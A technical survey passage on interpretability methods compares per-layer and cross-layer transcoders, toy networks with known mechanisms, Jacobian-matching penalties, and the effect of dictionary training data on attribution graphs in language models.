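Ameisen and colleagues compared per-layer and cross-layer transcoders trained with equal compute. Cross-layer transcoders did better on some measures and about equally well on others. Each cross-layer feature takes more compute to train, but a cross-layer dictionary reaches the same performance with far fewer features.

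Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues at five organizations repeated the comparison on GPT-2 in August 2025. They gave the per-layer transcoders four times as many features (131,072 compared with 32,768) to make the parameter counts roughly equal. They trained on 100 million tokens and computed replacement scores on 260 prompts, without pruning the graphs. Cross-layer transcoders generally scored higher when at most a few hundred features were active per token, but the researchers describe the per-layer results as "not dramatically worse". The order was the same on Llama 3.2 1B. These results suggest that extra parameters don't fully explain the cross-layer advantage, and that it is smaller than the gap between 0.61 and 0.37 might imply.

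The GPT-2 runs also showed that reconstruction error is a poor basis for choosing an architecture. Lower error went along with a higher replacement score within an architecture, but the relationship differed between architectures, so two dictionaries with the same error could have different scores.

Results from different projects are even harder to compare. Draye and colleagues report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 for cross-layer transcoders on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Both are well above the 18-layer model's scores, but the models and prompts differ, and Draye and colleagues didn't train per-layer transcoders for comparison.

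#### Architectures in between

To save decoder parameters, the August 2025 collaboration tried an incremental version of the cross-layer transcoder with shared decoder vectors. Each feature has one encoder vector and one decoder vector in each layer, and its activation in a given layer is the sum of the contributions from all its encoders up to that layer. With the same total number of features, this version can use as little computation as a per-layer transcoder, but storing the activations still takes more memory.

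The incremental transcoders performed about as well as per-layer transcoders with the same number of parameters. They matched ordinary cross-layer transcoders only after the researchers added a skip connection, a linear path around the features. A second variant used the same decoder vector in all layers, with a learned scale and offset for each layer, and did no better than the incremental version.

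Another compromise is to let each feature write only a few layers ahead. That would rule out the longest shortcuts and reduce the number of decoder vectors. The evidence so far comes from crosscoders, the shared dictionaries of the 2024 note, which reconstruct the residual stream as SAEs do. When Lindsey and colleagues widened the window from one layer to all 18, the loss improved steadily, and they found no point where adding layers stopped being worth the extra computation. A windowed dictionary performed about as well as a smaller unrestricted one trained with the same computation. They didn't measure whether a window makes circuits more faithful, which is the main reason to use one.

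#### A comparison on images

The cross-layer advantage doesn't appear in every setting. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) trained both architectures on CLIP, a model that matches images with written descriptions. Its vision transformer splits an image into patches and processes them alongside an extra token, CLS, that collects information about the whole image. The researchers replaced the MLP outputs in all 12 layers with transcoder outputs, either for all tokens or only for CLS, and measured how often the model still classified images correctly.

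| Image set | Original model | Per-layer, all tokens | Cross-layer, all tokens | Per-layer, CLS only | Cross-layer, CLS only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.65% | 53.89% | 51.12% | 61.40% | 61.74% |
| COCO | 43.12% | 39.54% | 39.12% | 43.22% | 43.36% |
| ImageNet-100 | 80.42% | 70.10% | 68.90% | 80.46% | 80.86% |

Per-layer transcoders gave slightly higher accuracy on all three image sets when all tokens were replaced. When only the CLS token was replaced, cross-layer transcoders led by less than half a percentage point. Both versions allowed 128 active features per token in each layer, but a late layer in the cross-layer version could also draw on the active features of every earlier layer. Even with these extra features, the cross-layer version gained almost nothing. However, accuracy measures only how well the replacement works as a whole. Chatzoudis and colleagues didn't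 build attribution graphs, so their results don't show whether one architecture would give clearer or more faithful circuits than the other.

### Features that crowd into early layers

Cross-layer transcoders can describe a computation as shallower than it is, which is the more serious objection to them. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 workshop paper, demonstrates this in a toy model and attributes it to the sparsity penalty, which favors early features. If this also happens in language models, cross-layer transcoders should have more active features in early layers than per-layer ones.

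To test this, the researchers trained both kinds of transcoder on GPT-2 small, using 100 million tokens and 10,000 features per layer. They tuned the penalty so that about 12 to 15 features were active per layer. They also trained all the per-layer transcoders together on a summed loss, which is normally unnecessary, so that joint training couldn't explain any difference. Layer 0 of the cross-layer version often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while the number was similar across layers in the per-layer version. Because the two setups were otherwise matched, this is good evidence that the architecture caused the crowding in layer 0.

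The pattern was less extreme in a larger model. Zhuo and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, with an average of 10 active features per layer that training could distribute unevenly. The number peaked at 14.4 in layer 16, around where the MLPs are hardest to reconstruct. The peak was in the same layer with JumpReLU, the activation function used in the GPT-2 runs. Early layers got more features than their low reconstruction error would justify, with 13.8 in layer 3, while the last layer got only 0.9. Zhuo and colleagues attribute both results to the ability of early features to write to later layers with little extra overhead. Cross-layer training therefore seems to favor early layers, but it doesn't always concentrate features in the first one. It is hard to say how strong this effect was without per-layer transcoders for the same model.

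The workshop paper's second test concerns attribution graphs for Gemma-2-2B. The researchers sorted the positive edges in each graph by the layer of the source feature and calculated how much of the total weight came from layers 0 to $n$:

$$C(n) = \frac{\sum_{\ell \le n} \sum_{e \in E_\ell} w_e}{\sum_{\ell} \sum_{e \in E_\ell} w_e}$$

Here $E_\ell$ is the set of positive edges that start at features in layer $\ell$, and $w_e$ is the weight of edge $e$. In the per-layer graphs, $C(n)$ rose roughly linearly from the first layer to the last. In the cross-layer graphs, layers 0 and 1 supplied nearly all the weight. The prompts were a mixture of memorized passages, handwritten examples and ordinary sentences from the internet. The paper reports 60 prompts in its text but 45 in the plot's caption.

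Part of this difference comes from how the graphs assign contributions to layers. A cross-layer feature is assigned to the layer where it reads, even if it writes mostly to much later layers. Suppose five "Copenhagen" features in layers 1, 5, 9, 13 and 17 each contribute 1 to the logit. In a per-layer graph, $C(n)$ rises in five equal steps. If one cross-layer feature in layer 1 replaces them all, its edge has a weight of 5 and $C(n)$ jumps to 100% at layer 1, although both graphs describe the same additions to the residual stream. Harmless merging of amplification chains would therefore also produce a jump at the start.

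Merging alone probably doesn't explain why layers 0 and 1 supply nearly everything. A feature that the model first computes in a middle layer, such as "Denmark" in the analogy, can't be a copy of a layer 1 feature, so it should still appear later in the graph. Its absence suggests a shortcut, unless the problem lies in this particular dictionary. For example, a few early features that are active on almost every token could dominate the sum of edge weights. The cross-layer transcoder came from Hanna and Piotrowski and the per-layer ones from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope collection, so they may differ in training text, width, sparsity and random seed as well as in architecture. The Gemma result is consistent with the GPT-2 result, but it can't isolate the effect of architecture.

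How much a cross-layer transcoder relies on early features can vary between tokens within a single dictionary, which is another reason not to generalize from one curve. In their vision study, Chatzoudis and colleagues measured how much each layer's features contributed to the reconstruction of each MLP output. For image patches, a layer's own features accounted for most of its output, while for the CLS token the contributions came from many layers, including early ones.

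### Two readings of the MIT license

Differences in where features are located matter most when they change the explanation. The workshop paper gives an example from the MIT license, a short software license included with much published code. After the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma-2-2B continues with "sell". The question is whether the model relies only on having memorized the license or also on grammar.

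In the per-layer graph, two groups of late features at the word "or" produce the answer, "sell". One group promotes any form of "sell", including "sold" and "selling". The other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more such verbs. Only "sell" fits both, and the two groups together bring its probability to nearly 100%. The verb-list features receive their input from the verbs in the prompt and from features for a legal or software context. A few direct edges also run from words specific to the license to the features for "sell". The researchers interpret this as general grammar with a small memorized correction.

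The cross-layer graph also has a feature for forms of "sell" and one that is active exactly at the commas in this list. But both connect mainly to features in layers 0 and 1, which either identify single tokens or are active regardless of the text. The researchers found no counterpart to the verb-list features. Taken alone, this graph suggests that the model has memorized the passage and looks it up.

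The researchers tested whether the verb-list features are general by generating 20 other prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and 20 control prompts without them. The features were active at the expected position in 11 of the 20 lists and in none of the controls. Steering the features to a moderately negative value changed the model's continuation from "sell" to "selling". The same intervention had a similar effect on a license the researchers made up, which the model can't have memorized.

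These experiments show that the features respond to a general pattern and can affect the output, but are weaker evidence about how the model arrives at "sell" in the real license. The steered features are in layers 22 and 25 of a 26-layer model, and they raise the scores of present-tense verbs almost directly. Subtracting their decoder vectors will lower those scores whether the model worked out the verb form from the list or retrieved the whole word from memory.

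The cross-layer transcoder's lack of a verb-list feature is also hard to interpret. The Gemma dictionaries again came from separate projects, and even SAEs that differ only in their random seed have many features they don't share. A second cross-layer transcoder might contain the verb-list feature, and a second per-layer one might lack it, but nobody has reported that comparison for this prompt. The researchers grant that the cross-layer reading could be correct, in which case the model would be looking up the passage and the per-layer transcoders would have introduced an intermediate step that the model doesn't take.

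A more direct test would interrupt the supposed step in the original model by removing information about verb tense from the input to the late MLPs, while leaving the rest of the residual stream unchanged at that point. If those MLPs use the list to choose the verb form, their output should favor "sell" over "selling" less strongly. If earlier layers have already determined the word, the change should make little difference. Unlike steering, which changes the late layers' output directly, this intervention would change their input.

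### Matching the architecture to the question

The most direct comparison of faithfulness so far does not clearly favor either architecture. Ameisen and colleagues perturbed features in the local replacement model, made the corresponding change in the original model, and compared the effects in the following layers, with attention frozen in both models. The direction of the effects matched the original about equally well for both architectures. One layer after the intervention, per-layer transcoders were closer to the original in both direction and size, but in the largest dictionaries their errors then grew slightly faster than those of cross-layer transcoders.

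If shortcuts made cross-layer transcoders much less faithful in general, this test should have shown some of the difference. But the test averages over many perturbations and covers only one model. A transcoder could do well on average and still omit the intermediate step a researcher wants to know about. Per-layer transcoders aren't faithful by default either, since they can use the wrong mechanism within a single layer.

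The better choice depends on what the graph is for. A cross-layer graph usually makes it easier to find which words in the prompt influenced the answer, and through which broad concepts, because it has shorter paths and fewer duplicate features. If an intermediate result is missing from a cross-layer graph, that is weak evidence that the model didn't compute it, because the training penalty favors leaving it out. For the same reason, an intermediate feature that does appear is more convincing. When a conclusion depends on a step being absent, it makes sense to trace the prompt with per-layer transcoders too and to test any step that appears only in their graph.

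For larger models, the choice may depend on the computing resources available. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B takes about 210 hours on one H100, a data center GPU. For Gemma 2 9B, they estimate about 3,800 hours for a transcoder with 5 million features and three times as much training text. Academic groups can manage smaller runs. Draye and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder with about a million features for Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on eight H100s. Researchers can train per-layer transcoders one layer at a time, which requires less memory.

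Cross-layer features also complicate the interventions meant to check the graph. Adding a feature's decoder vectors to the residual stream at every layer can count its effect twice, because the original model's output in layer 3 may already result from its output in layer 2. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this by calculating the changed MLP outputs once and holding them fixed up to a chosen layer. The measured effect then depends on the chosen layer, and fixing the outputs overwrites at least some of the knock-on effects in the layers before it. A per-layer feature writes to only one layer, so a researcher can change it there and let the rest of the model respond.

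## Testing transcoders where the true mechanism is known

When a per-layer and a cross-layer transcoder explain the same output differently, as they did for the MIT license, researchers need to know how the model computes that output to tell which one is wrong. They can know this for a small network if they set its weights by hand, and they can then train both kinds of transcoder on it. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* does this with a network that computes a logical function in two steps.

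### A network with two steps

The network has four inputs, a, b, c and d, each either 1 or −1, and computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). XOR is true when its two inputs differ, so the whole expression is true when a differs from b and c differs from d. The network consists of two MLP layers with a residual stream and no attention. Layer 0 has four neurons:

$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

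ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. If a is 1 and b is −1, then e is 1. For any other values of a and b, the sum inside the ReLU is −1 or −3, so e is 0. The neuron f covers the opposite case, so e + f is 1 exactly when a and b differ. Layer 1 has a single neuron that combines the results:

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

| True XORs | Number of inputs | e + f + g + h | i |
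|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Each of the nine values from a to i has its own direction in the residual stream. Layer 1 computes i from e, f, g and h. It isn't amplifying an existing value, because layer 0 never writes in the direction of i. If a researcher removes e, f, g and h from layer 1's input, i is always 0.

### What the two transcoders learned

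The researchers recorded the MLP inputs and outputs for all 16 possible inputs and trained JumpReLU transcoders with 32 features per layer. They tuned the sparsity penalty so that each input activated about two features in total across both layers. Both transcoders reconstructed the network's outputs perfectly.

The per-layer transcoder recovered the second step. The encoder weights of its layer 1 features were nonzero only for e, f, g and h, and these features were active only on the four inputs that make the expression true. The cross-layer transcoder never activated a layer 1 feature and instead used eight layer 0 features as a lookup table. Four of them each responded to one of the four inputs that make the expression true and wrote all the correct outputs, including i. The other four each detected that one of the XORs was false and canceled the corresponding outputs.

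A single feature can recognize a whole input because the inputs are simple. Suppose a feature's preactivation is a − b + c − d. It equals 4 for the input (1, −1, 1, −1) and at most 2 for every other input, so with a threshold of 3 the feature activates only on that input. It can then write e and g with its layer 0 decoder and i with its layer 1 decoder.

An attribution graph built from such a feature has an edge from the inputs straight to i, bypassing e and g. The graph therefore implies that suppressing e would leave i unchanged, but in the actual network, suppressing e on this input reduces i from 1 to 0. Measuring reconstruction error would not reveal this mistake, because the reconstruction is perfect.

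### Why the shortcut costs less

On a true input, two of the network's neurons are active in layer 0 and one in layer 1. A dictionary that copies these steps needs three active features, while the lookup table needs one. The network averages 1.25 active neurons over all 16 inputs. A table with one feature for each of the 12 inputs that activate any neuron would have an L0 of 0.75. The trained transcoder's L0 is about 2, higher than both figures, perhaps because the researchers standardized the outputs, which turns an inactive neuron into a nonzero target.

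A cross-layer feature also gets a discount on its decoder vectors. Suppose it writes to $N$ layers and each of its decoder vectors has length $d$. The usual penalty uses the length of the concatenated vector:

$$\sqrt{d^2 + d^2 + \cdots + d^2} = \sqrt{N}\, d$$

Adding the separate lengths would give $Nd$ instead. For four decoder vectors of length 1, the concatenated norm is 2 and the sum is 4. The researchers think switching to the sum is the most promising fix to try first, because one feature that writes to four layers would then be penalized as much as four features that write to one layer each.

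That equality no longer holds once the tanh in the penalty flattens. The table shows the penalty with $\lambda = 1$ for a weak activation ($c \cdot d \cdot a = 0.1$) and a strong one ($c \cdot d \cdot a = 1$).

| Dictionary | Penalty | Weak activation | Strong activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature, four decoders | Concatenated norm | 0.20 | 0.96 |
| One feature, four decoders | Summed norms | 0.38 | 1.00 |
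| Four features, one decoder each | Either | 0.40 | 3.05 |

Summing the norms removes nearly all of the discount for weak activations but makes almost no difference for strong ones. Applying the tanh to each decoder's norm separately and then adding the results would remove the discount at every strength, but it would also remove the incentive to merge amplification chains. A plain TopK transcoder doesn't penalize decoder norms, so extra decoders carry no penalty.

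The only reported trial of summed norms fits this calculation. In a public discussion of the work, a researcher who had tried them on cross-layer transcoders for Qwen 3 said that summed norms hardly changed the distribution of active features across layers, and that they widened the range of decoder norms and activations, which made $c$ harder to set. The experiment was informal and did not test whether the circuits were faithful.

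The paper also proposes a penalty on large differences in L0 between layers and a reward for features whose activations track those of real neurons in the same layer. The penalty could force unnecessary features into a layer that does little. The researchers had not yet tested either idea.

### Objections to the toy network

The researchers acknowledge that a lookup table may only be practical because the network has so few inputs. If the function is extended to $n$ pairs of inputs, the two-step network needs $2n + 1$ neurons, while a table needs $2^n$ features just to recognize the true inputs. For two pairs that is 5 neurons against 4 features, but for ten pairs it is 21 against 1,024. A transcoder for a language model therefore can't tabulate everything the model computes, though it could still tabulate what the model computes for very common phrases.

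One reader suggested testing both transcoders on input values other than 1 and −1, where a wrong mechanism should produce wrong outputs. For the input (1.4, −1.4, 0, 0), the network computes e = 1.8 and therefore i = 0.8. The lookup feature described above has a preactivation of 2.8, below its threshold of 3, so it contributes nothing to i. An exact copy of the layer 1 neuron would give the correct value of 0.8, but training on 16 inputs doesn't guarantee an exact copy.

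The researchers welcomed the idea but replied that correct outputs on new inputs wouldn't prove that a circuit is faithful, since different algorithms can give the same output on every input. The reader answered that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs.

Another reader asked whether the missing step matters, since a single layer can compute this function. The researchers replied that a transcoder is meant to show how the original network solves the task, and the original uses two steps. Interventions largely settle the question in this case, because suppressing e changes i in the network but not in the cross-layer account. The account therefore makes a wrong prediction even on the original 16 inputs.

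### Repeated data and the absolute-value network

Olah's example of a wrong mechanism within a single layer is a transcoder for a network that takes the absolute value of each of its inputs:

$$y_j = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_j) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_j)$$

In the training data, each input is usually 0 and otherwise a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data with a tanh penalty learns almost exactly the right features, one for positive values of each input and one for negative values.

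Olah then repeated one data point, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$, so that it made up 5% of the data. The transcoder learned an extra feature that recognizes $p$ and writes $p$:

$$p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

Here $\lambda$ and $b$ are the feature's scale and threshold. The network handles each input separately, with no special mechanism for $p$. The correct description needs three active features on $p$, but the new feature is enough by itself. The three ordinary features for these inputs also shifted so that they were inactive on $p$. Memorization requires both repetition and a sparsity penalty, and in Olah's experiments the product of the two determined whether the extra feature appeared.

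The difference appears when $x$ moves slightly away from $p$. With $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, lowering the second input from 1 to 0.9 changes the network's first three outputs to (1, 0.9, 1), while the memorized feature gives (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). In an attribution graph, the first output would appear to depend on the second and third inputs, which don't affect it.

#### Matching derivatives

The Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input, captures this error. At $p$, the network's Jacobian for the first three inputs has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The memorized feature's Jacobian consists entirely of ones. Olah therefore proposes adding a penalty for the difference between the two:

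$$\lVert J_{\mathrm{MLP}} - J_{\mathrm{T}} \rVert_F^2 = \mathbb{E}_v\left[K\, \lVert J_{\mathrm{MLP}}\, v - J_{\mathrm{T}}\, v \rVert^2\right]$$

$J_{\mathrm{T}}$ is the transcoder's Jacobian and $v$ is a random unit vector in $K$ dimensions. The left side takes too much compute to calculate during training, but the right side only requires moving the input slightly in a random direction and comparing how the two outputs change. In the toy network, this penalty removed the memorized feature, although some of the ordinary features remained slightly inaccurate.

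A transcoder might satisfy such a penalty without learning the right mechanism. For example, features with large weights but very negative biases could contribute a lot to the derivatives while being barely active. Olah suggests that the tanh penalty discourages this more than L1 does, because it penalizes weak activations more heavily.

In a real model, matching the Jacobian perfectly might not be desirable. If a model spreads one feature over ten neurons that also serve other features, the Jacobian contains one large component for the active feature and nine small ones for everything else those neurons do. A good transcoder should reproduce the large component and could ignore the rest. Olah presents all this as preliminary and advises low confidence in it.

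Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, attribute the problem to transcoders having a different mathematical form from the layers they imitate. They argue that this makes it hard to predict how the model will behave on text unlike the text studied. Their alternative splits the model's weight matrices into simple pieces that add up to the original weights. Training favors pieces that can be removed, in any combination, without changing the output whenever an input doesn't need them. In the XOR network, the layer 0 weights never write to i, so pieces that add up to those weights couldn't together form the shortcut. Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters.

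### From toy networks to language models

The two toy networks prove that a transcoder can have perfect or near-perfect reconstruction and still get the mechanism wrong, and they show some conditions that encourage this. We can't infer from them how often it happens in a large model, because that depends on how repetitive the text is, how many features are available, and how hard the computation is to replace with a lookup table.

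A language model with known parts is closer to the real case. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer model on short children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer to be active at a time. Most of these neurons have a clear meaning, such as loud sounds or the moral at the end of a story, so the correct dictionary for a layer is its list of neurons.

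The researchers trained a transcoder and an SAE on the middle layer, each with 8,192 features, of which 8 could be active at a time. For every neuron, they found the feature in each with the most similar output vector. The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. The transcoder also scored higher when they changed the number of active features or the training method, which supports using transcoders instead of SAEs to study computation.

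Still, 0.709 is a modest score, barely above the lenient 0.7 threshold for matching two features. Training didn't reach the exact solution even though the transcoder had the right number of features, the right sparsity and a form that could represent the layer exactly. Researchers working on an ordinary model don't have those advantages.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports a related experiment in which an MLP was trained to imitate a real one from Gemma 3 4B with the same architecture and number of neurons. Only 72.6% of the original neurons had a close match in the copy. The figure fell to 28.2% when the copy had half as many neurons, and to 6.3% when it had a quarter as many. Reconstruction error grew much more gradually as the copies got smaller. Training an MLP to imitate a layer's outputs therefore doesn't guarantee that it will recover the layer's neurons, even without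 a sparsity penalty.

### GPT-2's greater-than circuit

For some tasks, researchers have worked out part of a real model's mechanism without a transcoder. For example, given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 small should continue with a number above 11. Hanna, Liu and Variengien showed in 2023 that certain MLP neurons together raise the scores of later years and lower those of earlier ones. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* compares these neurons with features from a cross-layer transcoder.

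Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained the transcoder on 100 million tokens. The transcoder had 49,152 features per layer, an L0 of 79 and a next-token accuracy of 59%. The team built one attribution graph, for the prompt with 1711, and selected the 16 most influential features for each of the ten most likely outputs. For every starting year from 1700 onward, they measured how much each selected feature raised or lowered the score of every possible ending year. To do this, they added up the feature's decoder vectors, multiplied the sum by the feature's activation, and took the dot product with the vector for each ending year.

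The strongest features promote larger numbers. One in layer 8 is active before later years in ordinary text, even when they are written in Roman numerals. But it mainly promotes endings above 60 whatever the starting year, so it can promote 62 when the starting year is 90. Other features cover very narrow ranges. One contributes only for starting years from 6 to 14 and promotes endings between 10 and about 30. Another contributes only for 11.

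This is partly a result of how the scores are calculated. A feature's decoder vectors are fixed, so the boundary between the years it promotes and the years it suppresses can't move with the starting year. Comparing two numbers therefore takes several features that are active for different starting years. Neurons with fixed output vectors have the same limit, so a feature's failure to perform the comparison alone isn't evidence against the transcoder.

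Other features have no clear counterpart in the earlier circuit. One promotes even years after odd ones, and in ordinary text it activates before the second half of contrasts such as "pros and cons". Another promotes multiples of 5. A third promotes small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires, yet it ranked 14th of 137 features by influence.

The transcoder may have introduced these extra features, or the earlier analysis may have been unable to detect them. Hanna, Liu and Variengien chose neurons using results from many prompts, while Goodfire chose features from one. A preference for even numbers affects years on both sides of the boundary, so an analysis that looks for greater-than behavior over many prompts would tend to average it out. To test whether GPT-2 itself uses these features, researchers could reduce its activations along the corresponding directions and check whether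 it becomes less likely to choose even years. Goodfire didn't report such a test. Its results show that the transcoder finds relevant features, but not that it divides the computation the way GPT-2 does.

### Transcoder features that copy neurons

Researchers can compare a transcoder's derivatives with those of the MLP it replaces in any model, even one whose circuits are unknown. Each active feature adds a rank-one matrix, the outer product of its decoder and encoder vectors, to the transcoder's Jacobian. The Jacobian's rank, the number of independent directions in which the output can respond, is therefore at most the number of active features. In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues compared the Jacobians of transcoders with those of the MLPs in an 18-layer model and found that the match seemed to worsen as the transcoders grew. Their proposed replacement,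 in which each unit applies a matrix to the input instead of writing a fixed vector, matched the MLPs better at the same L0.

In October 2026, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* traced the match to neuron features, which are features whose encoder and decoder vectors both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of a single MLP neuron. Because neurons in these models can have positive or negative activations, each neuron can correspond to two features.

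Neuron features were common in the later layers of 13 openly available transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. Two thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, they made up 8.9% of the dictionary but 63.8% of all feature activations. In the last third of the layers, they made up at least 40% of the feature nodes in attribution graphs for every transcoder tested except one, which had about 38%.

The researchers then measured the cosine similarity between the Jacobians of the transcoder and the MLP in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. It was about 0.3 for the whole transcoder, about the same for the neuron features alone, and only about 0.05 for all the other features combined. By this measure, nearly everything the transcoder captures about how the MLP responds to small changes in its input comes from features that copy neurons.

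The comparison favors neurons to some extent, because an MLP's Jacobian is a sum of contributions from neurons. It also covers only very small changes to the input, whereas researchers usually test circuits with large ones. If Olah is right about superposition, even a good transcoder would not match perfectly. But in the later layers of the Gemma 3 models, the most active neurons alone scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than transcoders with the same number of active units, so the limit on active units can't account for the whole shortfall.

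Earlier work had located addition in Llama 3.1 8B in 28 neurons of one MLP layer. Transcoders for the model contained matching neuron features. Removing those features' contributions reduced accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%, and the researchers found no other features with strong effects on the task.

Transcoder features that don't match a neuron can still be meaningful. The researchers looked for features that detect particular two-word phrases, such as "social security". The best transcoder feature's strongest example contained the right phrase 75.6% of the time, while for single neurons this almost never happened. In a prompt asking for a translation of the Russian word for "red", two transcoder features specific to "red" resembled weighted sums of four neurons, none of which responded only to that color. Such features may combine neurons in a useful way, or they may describe the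 text well without matching a step in the model.

The training loss doesn't determine which directions these features take. Starting each encoder vector near a neuron's direction instead of at random raised the share of features with an encoder similarity above 0.5 to some neuron from 11% to 92%. Training reached the same loss, and did so faster. Two equally accurate transcoders could therefore lead to different explanations of what activates their features.

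A preliminary analysis of two cross-layer transcoders found that the more a feature writes to later layers, the less it resembles a neuron in its own layer (correlations from −0.59 to −0.93). The researchers suggest that the connections to later layers may not be faithful to the model. But cross-layer superposition would produce the same pattern, because a feature that several layers compute together needn't resemble any single neuron in the first of them. As in the MIT license case, removing the supposed intermediate result from the later layers' input could show which explanation is right.

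## Choosing the training text and matching it to the prompt

A language model accepts any text, unlike the XOR network with its 16 inputs, and a transcoder is trained on only a small sample of that text. If the traced prompt is unlike that sample, the graph may have error nodes where the important features should be, or features whose labels don't fit the prompt.

### How a mismatch appears in the graph

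Ameisen and colleagues traced an extreme example, a garbled jailbreak attempt. The prompt asked for a macro that searches for passwords, and the model refused. The graph has refusal features on the last tokens before the answer, but the trace stops at the scrambled words, where nearly all the nodes are error nodes. The graph therefore can't show whether the model recognized the hidden request or reacted to the strange spelling. Ameisen and colleagues don't find the errors surprising, because the prompt is so far from typical text.

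Ordinary prompts can have a milder form of the same problem because dictionaries tend to lack features for concepts that were rare in training. Suppose a feature is active on a fraction $p$ of tokens, reduces the squared error by $\Delta$ each time, and incurs a sparsity penalty of about $\lambda$. Its average benefit per token is

$$p\,(\Delta - \lambda)$$

Let $\lambda$ be 1. A feature for the end of a harmful request might have a $\Delta$ of 11 but be active on only one in 100,000 tokens of web text, for a benefit of 0.0001. A feature for a common phrase might have a $\Delta$ of 2 and be active on one token in 1,000, for a benefit of 0.001. If there is room for only one, training favors the phrase feature. In a collection of conversations where harmful requests are 100 times as common, the harmful-request feature has a benefit of 0.01, so training strongly favors it instead.

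When the right feature is missing, a related one may be active. Suppose an MLP outputs (3, 4) at the end of a harmful request, and the closest match in the dictionary is a feature for dangerous objects that outputs (3, 0). The error node then holds the remainder, (0, 4), which the dictionary can't represent. A later refusal feature with the encoder vector (1, 1) receives 3 from the dangerous-objects feature and 4 from the error node. A researcher who looks only at features would conclude that dangerous words caused the refusal, although more than half of the refusal feature's input came from the error node.

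### Subject matter and language

The direct evidence on subject matter comes from SAEs. In *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), SAEs trained only on medical text explained more variance than broad-domain SAEs and preserved more of the model's ability to predict text. Their reconstruction error was smaller and less linear, and their features corresponded more closely to clinical concepts. If transcoders behave the same way, training them on text that matches the prompt's subject should make error nodes smaller and features easier to label.

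Some researchers already use matched data to train transcoders for specialized models. *Chessformer* (2026) describes a cross-layer transcoder that covers two layers of a chess model and was trained on online blitz games, filtered in the same way as the model's training data. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) uses heart-cell data to train per-layer transcoders for a model that predicts cell types. To measure the benefit of matching, researchers would need to train a second transcoder for the same model on other data.

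Researchers studying a multilingual model must also choose whether to match the transcoders' training text to the prompts or to the model's own training data. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up 20% to 90% of the text. They trained the transcoders on equal amounts of all five languages, even for models trained mostly on English, to keep the features from favoring the dominant language. The replacement scores were between 0.75 and 0.8.

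With every mixture, middle-layer features in the 12-layer models tended to respond to several languages, while early and late features were more specific to one. The transcoders were all trained on the same balance of languages, so that balance can't explain any differences between the models. But Harrasse and colleagues didn't train a mostly English transcoder for comparison, so we don't know how many Arabic features it would have lacked. Equal numbers of tokens also don't guarantee equal coverage. The tokenizer splits many Arabic words into small fragments, so the same number of tokens contains fewer words in Arabic.

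### Conversations and web text

Kissane and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, tested how much it matters whether an SAE is trained on web text or conversations. They trained two SAEs on the same layer of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. One used 400 million tokens from the Pile, a large collection of pretraining text, and the other used 400 million tokens from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a set of chatbot conversations. They added conversation markers to the Pile text too, so the comparison reflects the text's content more than its format.

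| SAE training text | Test text | L0 | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | Conversations | 57 | 81% |
| Pile | Conversations | 75 | 75% |
| Conversations | Pile | 71 | 74% |
| Pile | Pile | 63 | 81% |

On unfamiliar text, each SAE activated more features but explained less. In an attribution graph, this would mean more feature nodes and larger errors.

The difference was greater for one specific behavior, refusing requests. Earlier work had found that a single direction in a model's activations largely controls whether the model refuses. Researchers compute this refusal direction by subtracting the average activation on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones. Kissane and colleagues needed more than 32 features from the Pile SAE to approximate this direction better than a single feature from the conversation SAE did. The conversation SAE's feature was active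 mainly at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal.

In the Pile SAE, the feature whose activation differed most between harmful and harmless instructions usually responded to the end of an assistant's answer. The feature with the next largest difference responded to line breaks, often in text about chemistry. A researcher who traced a refusal through substitute features like these could easily draw the wrong conclusion about its cause.

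Kissane and colleagues studied one small model and trained one SAE on each collection, so the exact numbers may not carry over. There seems to be no equivalent comparison for transcoders, let alone one that traces the same prompt with two transcoders that differ only in their training text. Yet researchers use transcoders on text unlike their training data. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) traces the written reasoning of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with transcoders trained on 10 billion tokens of web text. Such graphs can still be useful, but it matters how well the transcoders reconstruct the MLP outputs on that reasoning.

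### Base models and their fine-tuned versions

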